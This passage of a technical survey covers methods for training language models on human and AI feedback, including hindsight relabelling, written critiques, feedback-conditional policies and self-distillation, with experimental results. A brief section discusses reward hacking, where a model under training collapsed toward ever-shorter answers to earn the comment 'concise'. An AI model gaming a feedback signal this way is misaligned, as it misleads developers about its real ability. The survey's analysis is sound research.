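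The three-answer example gives a reason to expect this. Once a model has seen B as the worse answer, C becomes more likely than it was on the first attempt. A developer could use the same effect to improve answers, though this requires generating several of them. But the RLHF model had no training on requests for a second attempt, so its failure is unsurprising and is weak evidence for what Liu and colleagues infer about its understanding of what users want. The better answer in each CoH training pair is also an alternative to the worse one, not a correction of it. The model may learn to write another answer that is better overall without learning to find and fix a specific mistake.

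### Relabelling failures as successes

The "hindsight" in the name comes from robotics and reinforcement learning. Suppose a robot arm tries to push a puck to a target and misses. If the robot is rewarded only for hitting the target, it learns almost nothing from the attempt. *Hindsight experience replay*, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, stores the attempt a second time with the goal changed to the place where the puck stopped. The failed attempt then becomes a successful example of reaching that new goal.

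Labels for language models work in a similar way. Once "It reflects the sea" is relabelled as an example of a bad answer, a developer can train on it by imitation. Hindsight experience replay still needs a reinforcement learning algorithm, and it uses a measure of distance to determine whether the robot reached the new goal. CoH needs neither, because the human rating already determines which label fits each answer.

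The analogy is weaker in what the relabelled example teaches. Pushing a puck to the wrong place uses nearly the same movements as pushing it to the right place, so practice at one goal carries over to another. It is less obvious that learning to write bad answers helps a model write good ones. As with OpenChat, the benefit may come mainly from what good and bad answers have in common. CoH is meant to get more out of the bad answer by making it context for the good one.

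Tianjun Zhang and colleagues (2023) stayed closer to the robotics method in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*. They treat an instruction as a goal and the model's output as an attempt to reach it. If the output doesn't satisfy the instruction, their algorithm, *Hindsight Instruction Relabeling* (HIR), uses the feedback to replace the instruction with one that the output does satisfy. For example, a wrong answer to "give a correct answer to this problem" could become training data for "give a wrong answer to this problem". Pieter Abbeel, who co-wrote the CoH paper, also worked on HIR and on hindsight experience replay.

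Liu and colleagues describe HIR as a special case of CoH in which the chain has a length of one, and note that the pretraining method of Korbak and colleagues is similar. HIR fits this description in the layout of its training text, since each example has one instruction and one output, but the two methods use different losses. CoH uses only next-token prediction. By Liu and colleagues' account, HIR combines a likelihood loss with a contrastive loss, which typically teaches a model to tell matching pairs of instruction and output from mismatched ones, and an entropy loss, which affects how varied the output is.

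Zhang and colleagues tested HIR on 12 reasoning tasks from BigBench, a large collection of tests for language models, and found that it outperformed their baselines and roughly matched or beat supervised fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues tested CoH mainly on summaries and dialogue, where a rater's preference replaces a correct answer, and did not include HIR among their baselines. Their evidence that two answers in a sequence work better than one therefore comes from comparing CoH with conditional SFT.

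## Written critiques: training on the revised answer or on the critique itself

Unlike the paired answers in Chain of Hindsight, a written comment can point to a specific mistake, which lets a person or a model correct the answer before training. Training on such corrections improved one code model with only 78 examples. But when a model revised summaries, most of the improvement appeared even without a comment. Methods that keep the comment in the training text have matched reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, but the comments were brief and general, and the model that wrote them could see the correct answers.

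Let $y$ be a first answer to the prompt $x$, $c$ a comment on it and $y'$ a revised answer. The methods differ in what the model reads and what it learns to write:

| Method | The model reads | It learns to write | Training raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning from language feedback | Prompt | Revised answer | $\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)$ |
| Training a reviser | Prompt, first answer, comment | Revised answer | $\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x, y, c)$ |
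| Critique fine-tuning | Prompt, first answer | Comment | $\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)$ |
| ALT and the feedback-conditional policy | Comment, prompt | First answer | $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)$ |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Suppose the poor answer is "It reflects the sea" and the comment is "The sea is not the cause". Critique fine-tuning teaches a model to write the comment, while the feedback-conditional policy (FCP) learns to write the poor answer when that comment comes before the prompt. Tayal and colleagues describe methods like the FCP as learning to get from a critique to a correction, but that description fits a reviser better.

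### Imitation learning from language feedback

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, described a procedure that uses the comment and then drops it:

1. A language model answers a prompt.
2. A person writes a comment on the answer.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the answer and the comment, and writes several revisions.
4. A scoring rule picks the revision that best follows the comment.
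5. The developers fine-tune a model to produce that revision from the prompt alone.

The procedure only works if the model in step 3 can follow a comment. To test this, Scheurer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models sentences with up to ten offensive words and asked them to remove up to three specific words. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. A model with about 6.7 billion parameters did so 8.7% of the time, and the smaller ones about 1%. This limit applies to 2022 models, but it explains why the experiments on summaries used only the largest ones.

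For the main experiment, Scheurer and colleagues wrote comments on 100 summaries of Reddit posts. InstructGPT wrote 20 revisions of each summary, and they chose the one whose embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, was closest to that of the comment. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 chosen revisions. On new posts, evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, counting ties as half. GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries scored 44%, and InstructGPT scored 35%. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the lead over training on unrevised summaries could be due to chance. When evaluators compared the two fine-tuned models directly, the one trained on revisions won 57% of the time, also with a standard error of five points.

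#### Five thousand comments

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* named the method imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) and tested it on 5,000 posts. For each post, a paid annotator compared two summaries, commented on the most important shortcoming of a third, and wrote an ideal summary. The researchers could therefore compare three kinds of feedback from the same people on the same posts. Collecting the data and running the human evaluations cost $40,000.

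They also changed how the program chose among the revisions, now five per summary. An instruction-tuned model answered differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether a revision followed the comment or improved the summary, and the program kept the revision with the highest average probability of "yes". Evaluators preferred that revision to a random one 56% of the time. The old rule, based on embeddings, did no better than chance on these more varied comments. Evaluators preferred the longest revision to a random one 65% of the time, so they seem to have liked longer summaries, at least within the 48-token limit.

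The table shows how often evaluators preferred each model's summaries to the annotators' ideal ones. The standard errors are between 1.6 and 1.9 points.

| Model | Preferred to human summaries |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the first summaries | 22.5% |
| GPT-3, trained on the first summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3, trained on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3, trained on revisions (ILF) | 31.3% |
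| ILF, with a reward model choosing the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

These percentages are lower than in the 2022 experiment partly because the human summaries were better. Evaluators preferred them to the Reddit users' own summaries 72% of the time. Surprisingly, training on revisions did at least as well as training on these strong human summaries, but the 2.4-point difference is only about one standard error if the two figures are independent.

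With only 100 comments, ILF did no better than training on the first summaries, and did worse than the model that wrote those summaries. The researchers suspect that the comments explain why the results differed from those in 2022. They wrote the 2022 comments themselves and often specified what the new summary should include, whereas the annotators' comments varied more.

#### How much the comment contributes

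Evaluators also compared the revisions with the first summaries. They preferred the revision 59.4% of the time when the model had only instructions to improve the summary, 63.9% when it also saw the comment, and 69.1% when the program then chose the best of five revisions. Since 50% would mean no improvement, the model made about two-thirds of the gain from revising with a comment even without one. The comment had a clearer effect on what the model changed. Revisions addressed the comment's most important point 30.8% of the time when the model didn't see the comment, 49.6% when it did, and 57.4% when the program also chose the best of five.

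The revisions may also have been easier to learn from than the human summaries. They were more predictable to GPT-3 even before fine-tuning, which suggests they were closer to its own style. But training on revisions changed GPT-3's distribution more than training on human summaries did, measured by KL divergence in both directions. The researchers had expected the opposite, so closeness to the model's own style is at best part of the explanation.

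### Does a comment carry more information than a comparison?

Scheurer and colleagues prefer written comments because a choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information and leaves out the rater's reasons.

The annotators' comparisons allow a rough test of this argument. The researchers used them to train a reward model, which then chose the best of 64 summaries by the model that wrote the first summaries. The chosen summaries did better than those from ILF and every other fine-tuned model. But this method needed 64 summaries for each post and ILF needed only one, so the result doesn't settle which kind of feedback is more informative. Using both kinds gave the best result, 50.8%. Models therefore seem to learn partly different things from comments and comparisons, although this figure comes from a separate evaluation with different competing summaries.

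The amount of human work also depends on more than the information in each judgement. Writing a comment takes longer than choosing between answers. Once trained, a reward model can score any number of new answers without further human work, but ILF needs a new comment for every answer it revises.

The researchers also connect ILF to the Bayesian account of RLHF. They start from an ideal distribution of answers, $p^*$, in which probability grows with a reward $R$. Let $q(y')$ be the chance that the process of answering, commenting and revising produces $y'$. The loss for one prompt is then

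$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{y'} q(y')\,\frac{p^*(y')}{q(y')}\,\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x), \qquad p^*(y') \propto \exp\big(\beta R(y')\big).$$

A developer can sample from $q$ by collecting comments and revisions, and the fraction corrects for the difference between $q$ and $p^*$. But nobody can calculate $q$, because it includes the probability that a person writes a given comment. The researchers therefore assume that $q$ is the same for every revision. They then let $\beta$ grow without limit, which puts all the weight on the revision with the highest score and reduces the method to ordinary SFT on that revision. However, a target with unlimited $\beta$ keeps only the highest-scoring answers, which fits poorly with their claim that ILF, unlike reinforcement learning, aims for a varied set of good answers.

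### Repairing programs

Code allows a more objective evaluation because a program either passes its tests or fails. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) applied ILF to CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters. The model wrote 30 programs for each of the 974 short Python problems in the MBPP dataset, which have three tests each. For 321 problems, none of the programs passed.

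Annotators picked a failed program that looked easy to fix, explained what was wrong with it, and repaired it with as few changes as possible. This took 27 minutes per program on average and cost $23. After quality checks, 195 examples remained.

CodeGen-Mono could barely use the comments at first. Given one worked example, it repaired a program correctly in 2.0% of attempts with the right comment and 0.4% with an unrelated one. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a separate copy as a reviser, using 44 of the human repairs. On other problems that the original model had failed to solve, the reviser succeeded in 19% of attempts and solved 61% of the problems at least once in 30 attempts. Unlike repeated conditioning on labels, the revision step can thus supply good answers that a model almost never produces by itself.

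Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the original model on 78 correct repairs, one for each solved problem. The table compares its success rate per attempt on about 100 test problems with the rates after training on other solutions to the same training problems.

| Source of the training programs | Success per attempt |
|---|---|
| No further training | 26% |
| Official MBPP solutions | 22% |
| InstructGPT's comments and repairs, best version | 25% |
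| Human repairs | 33% |
| Human comments, repairs by the reviser (ILF) | 36% |

Most of the ten-point gain from 78 examples doesn't require the reviser. Training directly on the human repairs gained seven points, and with 10 attempts per problem the two methods tied at 68%. ILF also used 44 human repairs to train its reviser. Its practical advantage is that people only had to comment on the remaining programs.

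Training on the official solutions lowered the success rate, even though they were correct too. Chen and colleagues found that the original model gave a very low probability to more of the official solutions than of the repairs. The repairs kept most of the model's own code and changed only what was wrong. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning does less damage when the training data comes from the current model.

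InstructGPT's comments were much worse than the annotators'. In a sample of 50, 14% stated that no changes were necessary, although every program had failed, and 8% were irrelevant. Human comments addressed 1.8 bugs on average, against 1.1 for InstructGPT's. However, the more bugs a comment addressed, the less often the reviser produced a working program. The comparison in the table doesn't isolate the effect of better comments, because in the InstructGPT version the model wrote both the comments and the repairs, and the repairs were often correct even when the comments were wrong.

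*Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) combines the research group's earlier work on code and summaries. It concludes that learning from human comments is more effective and needs fewer examples than training on demonstrations alone. The code results support this when the demonstrations are the official solutions, but only weakly when they are human repairs.

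Other papers use cheaper sources of comments. In the first stage of Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a model criticises its own answers against written principles, revises them and trains on the revisions. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) uses thoughts that people wrote down about a chatbot's replies. It selects thoughts of at least six words that express dissatisfaction with a reply's relevance, style or scope, and uses them to guide rewrites for training. For comparison, it also makes rewrites guided by the messages users sent to the chatbot, which revealed fewer cases of dissatisfaction.

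### Learning the edits, the revision process or the critique

*Second Thoughts* (2022), by Ruibo Liu and colleagues, trains a language model on the edits that turn a text that conflicts with a human value into one that respects it. An algorithm finds a short series of insertions, deletions and replacements, and the model learns to write out the whole series. Reinforcement learning then refines the result. Liu and colleagues reported better results than their baselines on three sets of moral questions. A person can inspect the edits and correct them. Like a comment, the edits can show where the problem is, but they don't explain it.

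To train SelFee (2023), a chat model from the South Korean university KAIST, its developers had ChatGPT comment on existing answers and revise them until it had no further changes to suggest. They then fine-tuned LLaMA models on the full sequence of answers, comments and revisions. SelFee comments on its own answers and revises them before it replies, and its developers reported better answers when they made it revise more times. Each revision makes the reply slower and more expensive, which ILF avoids by training on the final answer alone.

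Critique fine-tuning trains a model on the critique and leaves out the revised answer. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) used 50,000 questions, mostly on mathematics and science, each paired with an answer. Roughly half of the answers were wrong. GPT-4o wrote a detailed critique of each answer, and the researchers trained models to write the critique from the question and answer. They then tested the models on solving problems, which this training had not included. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

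| Training | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| SFT on the original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| SFT on answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| Critique fine-tuning | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

The comparison with GPT-4o's own answers is the most useful because both models learned from the same teacher. Training on critiques scored 3.5 to 11.8 points higher across the three base models. Length doesn't seem to explain this, since shorter critiques still reached 55.2 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Critiques from the weaker GPT-4o mini reached 52.0. Wang and colleagues' model also scored 50.2 on five benchmarks, close to the 50.9 of SimpleRL, a model trained with reinforcement learning, and took 8 hours of GPU time to train instead of 1,152. The 8 hours exclude the computation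 GPT-4o used to write the critiques, and SimpleRL had less help from a stronger model.

Critique fine-tuning depends heavily on detailed critiques. When Luo and colleagues used it with the short, general comments from their FCP experiments, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 27.0 to 9.1. A detailed critique of a solution contains worked mathematics, so a model that learns to write one also practises solving the problem, which it doesn't do when it learns to write a comment such as "incoherent and incomplete".

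### ALT: putting a grade into words

ALT (alignment with textual feedback) keeps the comment in the training text as a condition. The method, described in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues), follows nearly the same loop as Quark. Quark uses new tokens for its five grades, while ALT uses ordinary phrases, such as "very toxic" and "nontoxic", whose meanings the model already learned in pretraining.

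Lloret and colleagues implemented both ALT and Quark for summarizing Reddit posts, using the same reward model to sort the summaries into five groups. ALT labeled the groups with phrases ranging from "Excellent" to "Horrible", while Quark used special tokens. GPT-4 preferred ALT's summaries to PPO's 50% of the time, and Quark's to PPO's 36% of the time. The phrases carry no more information about a summary than Quark's tokens do, so ALT's advantage probably comes from their familiar meaning. ALT's summaries were also shorter than PPO's, at 46 tokens compared with 68.

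ALT reached this result with about 19,000 training prompts, compared with 116,000 for PPO. But it sampled 96 summaries per prompt, about 1.8 million in total, and scored them with the reward model, so it did not necessarily use less computation.

Lloret and colleagues report that ALT reduced the average toxicity score of the worst continuation by 62% compared with PPO, from 0.218 to 0.082. This is probably an overestimate, because the PPO score came from the original Quark experiments, which used an older version of the Perspective API. When Lloret and colleagues rescored Quark's model with the newer version, its score fell from 0.196 to 0.148. PPO's score might have fallen too. ALT still clearly beat the rescored Quark, although ALT's loss also included a term that rewards varied output.

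For dialogue, GPT-3.5 Turbo replaced the reward model and labeled each answer with one of four phrases, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". After 20 rounds, the number of answers in the best category had risen by 49% and the number of harmful answers had fallen by 50%. The model trained with ALT produced fewer harmful answers than one trained with DPO and was almost as helpful. GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied both the training labels and these measurements, so the results partly reflect how well the model learned to produce answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo rates highly.

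#### Free-form comments did not help

Lloret and colleagues also let GPT-3.5 Turbo comment on summaries in its own words. After six rounds, the trained model's summaries had changed noticeably but were no better. GPT-4 preferred them to the original SFT model's 51% of the time and to PPO's 33% of the time. Lloret and colleagues suspect the comments were unreliable, because GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary. It was more consistent when it had to choose from a fixed list.

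Feedback from running a program is more dependable. *LETI* (2024) trains a code model on its own programs, the feedback from running them, such as error messages, and a token that marks each program as correct or faulty. With textual feedback, the model needed fewer than half as many training steps to match its performance with binary feedback alone, and the quality of its programs improved. This is more direct evidence that detail helps than ALT's results with preset phrases, since an error message contains information that a pass-or-fail label lacks.

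### The feedback-conditional policy

Three years after the first ILF experiments, Luo and colleagues successfully trained models conditioned on free-form comments. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on mathematics problems and separately on general reasoning questions. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote the comments.

In the offline stage, the base model first writes eight answers to each problem. Luo and colleagues drop the problems where all eight are right or all eight are wrong, then pick one correct and one incorrect answer for each remaining problem. GPT-5-nano comments on both. Each training text consists of the comment (enclosed in two special markers), the problem and the answer, and the loss is computed only on the answer. In the ideal case, this yields the posterior described earlier.

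The online stage repeats four steps:

1. The program draws a positive comment $c^+$ from a pool of comments on good answers.
2. The model writes four answers to each problem with $c^+$ as the condition.
3. GPT-5-nano writes a new comment $c$ on each answer.
4. The model trains on the answers with $c$, not $c^+$, as the condition.

The last step keeps failed attempts from being labeled as good answers. If the model tries to write a "Correct and clear" answer but makes a mistake, the answer goes into the training data paired with the criticism it received. SteerLM handled its self-generated answers the same way.

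#### Accuracy

Luo and colleagues compared the FCP with GRPO and with *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, which is SFT on correct answers only. GPT-5-nano gave the numerical scores for GRPO in the same response as its comments, so the FCP and GRPO had the same reviewer. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
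|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Offline FCP | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| FCP with online rounds | 38.7 | 47.8 |

The FCP also learns from wrong answers and the comments on them, but after offline training it did slightly worse than a model trained only on correct answers. Nearly all of the improvement in mathematics came from the online rounds, which fits the results from Quark.

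With online rounds, the FCP and GRPO were equally good at mathematics. Their 0.3-point difference is smaller than the effect of one problem on AIME, a 30-question competition that supplied two of the five benchmarks. The FCP led by 5.0 points on the 2024 AIME and trailed by 5.8 on the 2025 one. In general reasoning, the FCP led GRPO by 3.9 points, but by only 0.3 when GRPO followed rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

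The FCP's result also depended on its settings. It averaged 35.3 on mathematics in the default online configuration, with 512 problems per round and one update. Using 2,048 problems per round and four updates raised this to 38.7, the figure in the table. Luo and colleagues report results for different settings only for the FCP, so it is unclear how much GRPO would have gained from similar tuning.

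They also tried comments in the style of ordinary users, such as "I'm satisfied with the final result", instead of a professional reviewer's. Average accuracy was 32.8, which is 2.5 points below the default but 5.8 above the base model. This is encouraging for developers who have many casual reactions and few expert reviews. However, GPT-5-nano wrote these reactions too, with the correct answer in its prompt, whereas real users often don't know whether a solution is right.

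#### What the conditions control

The offline FCP's earlier figures of 68.5% under a positive comment and 17.1% under a negative one come from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Under the mixed comment "Correct and clear, though slightly verbose with superfluous code", 74.3% of answers contained code, compared with 22.7% under the positive comment. Accuracy was 53.9%, below the base model's 63.8%, even though the mixed comment begins with "Correct".

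The model can choose to include code, but conditioning alone can't make its solution correct. If GPT-5-nano judged accurately, nearly every answer that received a comment beginning with "Correct" would be correct, and so would nearly every answer from the ideal policy. The trained model falls far short of that on new problems, where it has to find the solution itself.

This result is also relevant to one of Luo and colleagues' main arguments for text. They compare the FCP to an image generator that can draw a banana surfing because it has seen captions about bananas and captions about surfers. Similarly, a model might combine the good parts of many mixed comments into an answer better than any in its training data. They report no experiment that isolates this effect, and the code example suggests a model can pick up the unwanted part of a mixed comment more readily than the wanted part.

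#### How "concise" made the answers collapse

Many of the positive comments praised an answer for being concise. When Luo and colleagues used them as conditions in the online rounds, the model's answers became shorter and shorter, and training became unstable. When the model is conditioned on "concise", it writes a short answer, GPT-5-nano labels that answer concise, and training then makes short answers more likely under that condition. The next round starts from these shorter answers.

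Under the earlier formula for repeated rounds, this can happen quickly. Suppose a short solution and a long one are equally likely at first, and the short one is twice as likely to draw the comment "correct and concise". In the ideal case, each round doubles the odds of the short solution, so after five rounds it is 32 times as likely as the long one. The short solution gains even if both are correct. The effect is worse on harder problems, because a model that has to keep its answer short may leave out reasoning it needs.

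Luo and colleagues solved the problem by removing comments about length from the pool. Answers then grew steadily longer, as they usually do in GRPO training on mathematics. Developers therefore have to check the conditions for unintended incentives, much as they would check a reward function.

Luo and colleagues argue that the FCP avoids reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task. As evidence, they point out that GPT-5-nano's scores rose less for the FCP than for GRPO, while accuracy was about the same. This shows that the FCP optimized the score less directly. But GRPO's higher scores didn't come with lower accuracy, so the experiment gives little evidence that either method had a serious problem with reward hacking. The collapse in length is a failure similar to reward hacking, except that the model optimized for a comment instead of a score.

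#### Hidden scores and correct answers

Luo and colleagues write that the FCP needs no verifier, no conversion to numbers and no data filtering. This is true of the loss, which contains no score, but not of the whole experiment. Choosing one correct and one incorrect answer per problem requires checking the answers, and dropping the problems that don't have both is a form of filtering. The positive comments for the online rounds came from a pool that Luo and colleagues selected using GPT-5-nano's numerical scores.

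GPT-5-nano also had the correct final answer in its prompt, with instructions to use it when judging correctness. It was therefore doing much the same job as a verifier, but giving the result in words. The experiment doesn't show how well the FCP would do on tasks where no one has a correct answer, such as giving advice, which are the tasks for which Luo and colleagues consider written feedback most natural.

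The comments were less detailed than the term "verbal feedback" suggests. GPT-5-nano was prompted to summarize an answer using only adjectives and adverbs, without mentioning where the answer went wrong or how to improve it. The published examples of reviewer comments follow this pattern, rating qualities such as correctness, clarity and completeness. They are closer to SteerLM's attribute scores put into words than to the annotators' explanations in ILF.

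## Using the model that has seen the feedback as a teacher

A feedback-conditional policy needs a well-chosen comment in its prompt for every question. Users don't add one, and a developer who adds it for them can choose badly, as the trouble with "concise" showed. Several methods from 2026 therefore use feedback only during training. The model acts as the teacher when it is shown the feedback, and it learns to match the teacher's predictions when it is shown only the question. In its developers' tests, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) clearly beat GRPO on programming problems, and the text of the error messages contributed to the gain. Other groups that reran the comparison found smaller leads, and on mathematics SDPO has at best roughly matched GRPO and at worst collapsed.

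### How SDPO scores each token

Hübotter and colleagues repeat four steps:

1. The model samples several answers to a question $x$.
2. The environment returns feedback on each answer $y$. For a program, this might be an error message with the line number and the input that caused the crash.
3. The same model, now as the self-teacher, reads the question with extra material $f$ and an instruction to solve the question correctly. In the published template, $f$ is a successful answer from the same group or, if there is none, the feedback on the failed attempt. The self-teacher writes nothing and only gives its own next-token probabilities along $y$.
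4. Training moves the probabilities that the model gives without $f$ towards those of the self-teacher.

The loss for one answer is

$$L_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\text{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})]\big),$$

where sg, for "stop gradient", tells the training program to treat the self-teacher as fixed during the update. Without it, training could also close the gap from the wrong side, by teaching the self-teacher to ignore the feedback.

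The FCP imitates the answer that drew a comment, while the self-teacher should avoid the mistake that the comment describes. SDPO never trains the self-teacher to do this directly. It relies on the instruction in the prompt and the model's existing ability to follow corrections.

The gradient of the SDPO loss has the same form as in reinforcement learning, with an advantage for every possible next token $v$ at every position:

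$$A_t^{\text{SDPO}}(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad A^{\text{GRPO}} = r - \text{mean}(r).$$

Like Hübotter and colleagues' version, the GRPO advantage here omits division by the standard deviation. It has no $t$ or $v$ because every token in an answer gets the same value.

In one of their examples, the question asks for a short Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, answers with `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback is "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so the fix is `range(1, n)`. When Qwen3-8B rescored its answer with the feedback, but no corrected program, in its prompt, most of its probabilities barely moved. The changes were concentrated at the mistake, where the tokens that gained probability were ones that leave out $n$.

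Suppose that after `n` the student gives the plus sign a probability of 0.9 and the closing bracket 0.08, while the self-teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.75. The advantages are $\log(0.2/0.9) \approx -1.5$ for the plus sign and $\log(0.75/0.08) \approx 2.2$ for the bracket. If two answers in a group of eight had passed and this one had failed, GRPO would give each of its tokens an advantage of $-0.25$. It would give the missing bracket no credit, because GRPO only scores tokens that the model wrote.

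But in the same example, the feedback adds a requirement that isn't in the question, which asked for all numbers from 1 to $n$. The student trains without seeing the feedback, so it learns to leave out $n$ by default.

### Programming, science and tool use

The main test used 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6, with error messages and failed tests as feedback. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 48.8% after training with SDPO, and 41.2% after training with GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Hübotter and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4 scores 40.5% on the public leaderboard, but the comparison is hardly fair because the SDPO model seems to have been trained on the same problems, with half of the tests held back for the final evaluation.

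They also tried SDPO where the only feedback is whether an answer is right. In this setting, the self-teacher sees a successful answer from the same group. The table shows the best accuracy, in percent, within five hours of training.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
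| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

Hübotter and colleagues report aggregate scores of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO. Most of that lead comes from one entry, Olmo3 on chemistry, where SDPO scored 23.3 points higher. Over the other nine entries, SDPO's average lead was about one point, and GRPO scored higher on biology with both models and on tool use with Olmo3.

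SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average. In one chemistry example, the GRPO model used 5,549 tokens, wrote "Wait" 25 times and got the answer wrong, while the SDPO model got it right in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues think SDPO is removing empty phrases. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, question whether such phrases are empty. They found that a teacher given a lot of information, which has little reason to express doubt, trains the student to stop expressing it too. In mathematics, this shortened the answers but sometimes cut performance by up to 40%. The harm fell on unfamiliar problems, where doubt can prompt a model to try another approach.

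### How much the text contributes

SDPO differs from GRPO both in using text and in scoring each token separately. To separate the effects of these two differences, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, which leaves one number per answer, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, so the extra information from the text helps even when it is reduced to one number. Scoring each token separately did better still.

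They also varied what the self-teacher reads:

| Shown to the self-teacher | Self-teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A successful answer | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Adding the error output to a successful answer raised the student's final accuracy by 5.7 points. This is some of the cleaner evidence for textual feedback, since the model, the problems and the training method stayed the same. However, error output alone did no better than GRPO. If the template described above applied in this experiment, the error messages mattered on problems that no answer in the group had solved, where GRPO gets no training signal.

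The last row shows a risk of copying. When the failed attempt was in its prompt, the self-teacher stayed closer to that attempt, and its new programs produced the same output as the failed one 30% of the time instead of 10%.

SDPO worked better with stronger models, as expected of a method that relies on the model understanding a correction. Its lead over GRPO was small with the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mixing SDPO's and GRPO's advantages helped a 0.6-billion-parameter model but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

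The self-teacher also needs some stability. If it changes with the student at every step, training eventually diverges, and accuracy peaked at 36.1%. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a self-teacher frozen at the start, and up to 50.6% with one that followed the student slowly. By the end of training, the student was more accurate than the original self-teacher, so the student's accuracy isn't limited to that of its first teacher.

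The average score on tests unrelated to the training task fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. Ordinary SFT on the self-teacher's successful programs, which resembles the revision methods of the previous section, lowered that average to 41.4 and reached only 42.7% on LiveCodeBench. These results agree with the earlier evidence that training on the model's own samples does less damage.

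#### Problems the model cannot solve yet

Unlike GRPO, SDPO can start learning on a problem before any answer succeeds, because error messages from failed attempts are still informative. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, training on one problem at a time. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept the feedback in context. The self-teacher's initial accuracy was below 1% on almost all of the hard problems in this experiment. It could apparently identify which parts of a program to change without being able to write a correct one.

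### Does the teacher recognise mistakes?

A model that has been given the right answer can also move its output towards that answer without identifying what was wrong with the first attempt. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested this in a related method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), in which a frozen teacher reads a full worked solution. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, note that OPSD and SDPO appeared independently within days of each other, and they count more than two hundred works in the field that OPSD opened.

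Qiu and Agarwal gave teachers mathematics problems that the student had failed in all 12 attempts. Adding the solution to the prompt raised the accuracy of a teacher with 4 billion parameters from 1.1% to 64.2%. But when given the beginning of an answer that already contained an error, teachers of three sizes detected the error at most 25.5% of the time, even with the solution in the prompt. They also didn't reliably assign higher token probabilities to correct answers than to incorrect ones.

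They also trained students with teachers that had not read the solution. These students scored higher than those whose teachers had read it, by 15 points with 4 billion parameters and by 9 points with 8 billion. In this comparison, the teachers used Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, and the students did not. The students therefore seem to have gained from the teacher's mode of reasoning, not from the solution. When teacher and student used the same mode, OPSD produced no lasting improvement.

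This explanation doesn't directly apply to SDPO. If an SDPO teacher saw no feedback and used the same mode as the student, its predictions would be almost identical to the student's, so the student would have almost nothing to learn. A worked solution also provides different information from an error message about the student's own program. Still, the results weaken the claim that a model given the right information will find its own mistakes, and they are a reason to test each such method against a teacher that lacks the information.

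### Learning from a second attempt

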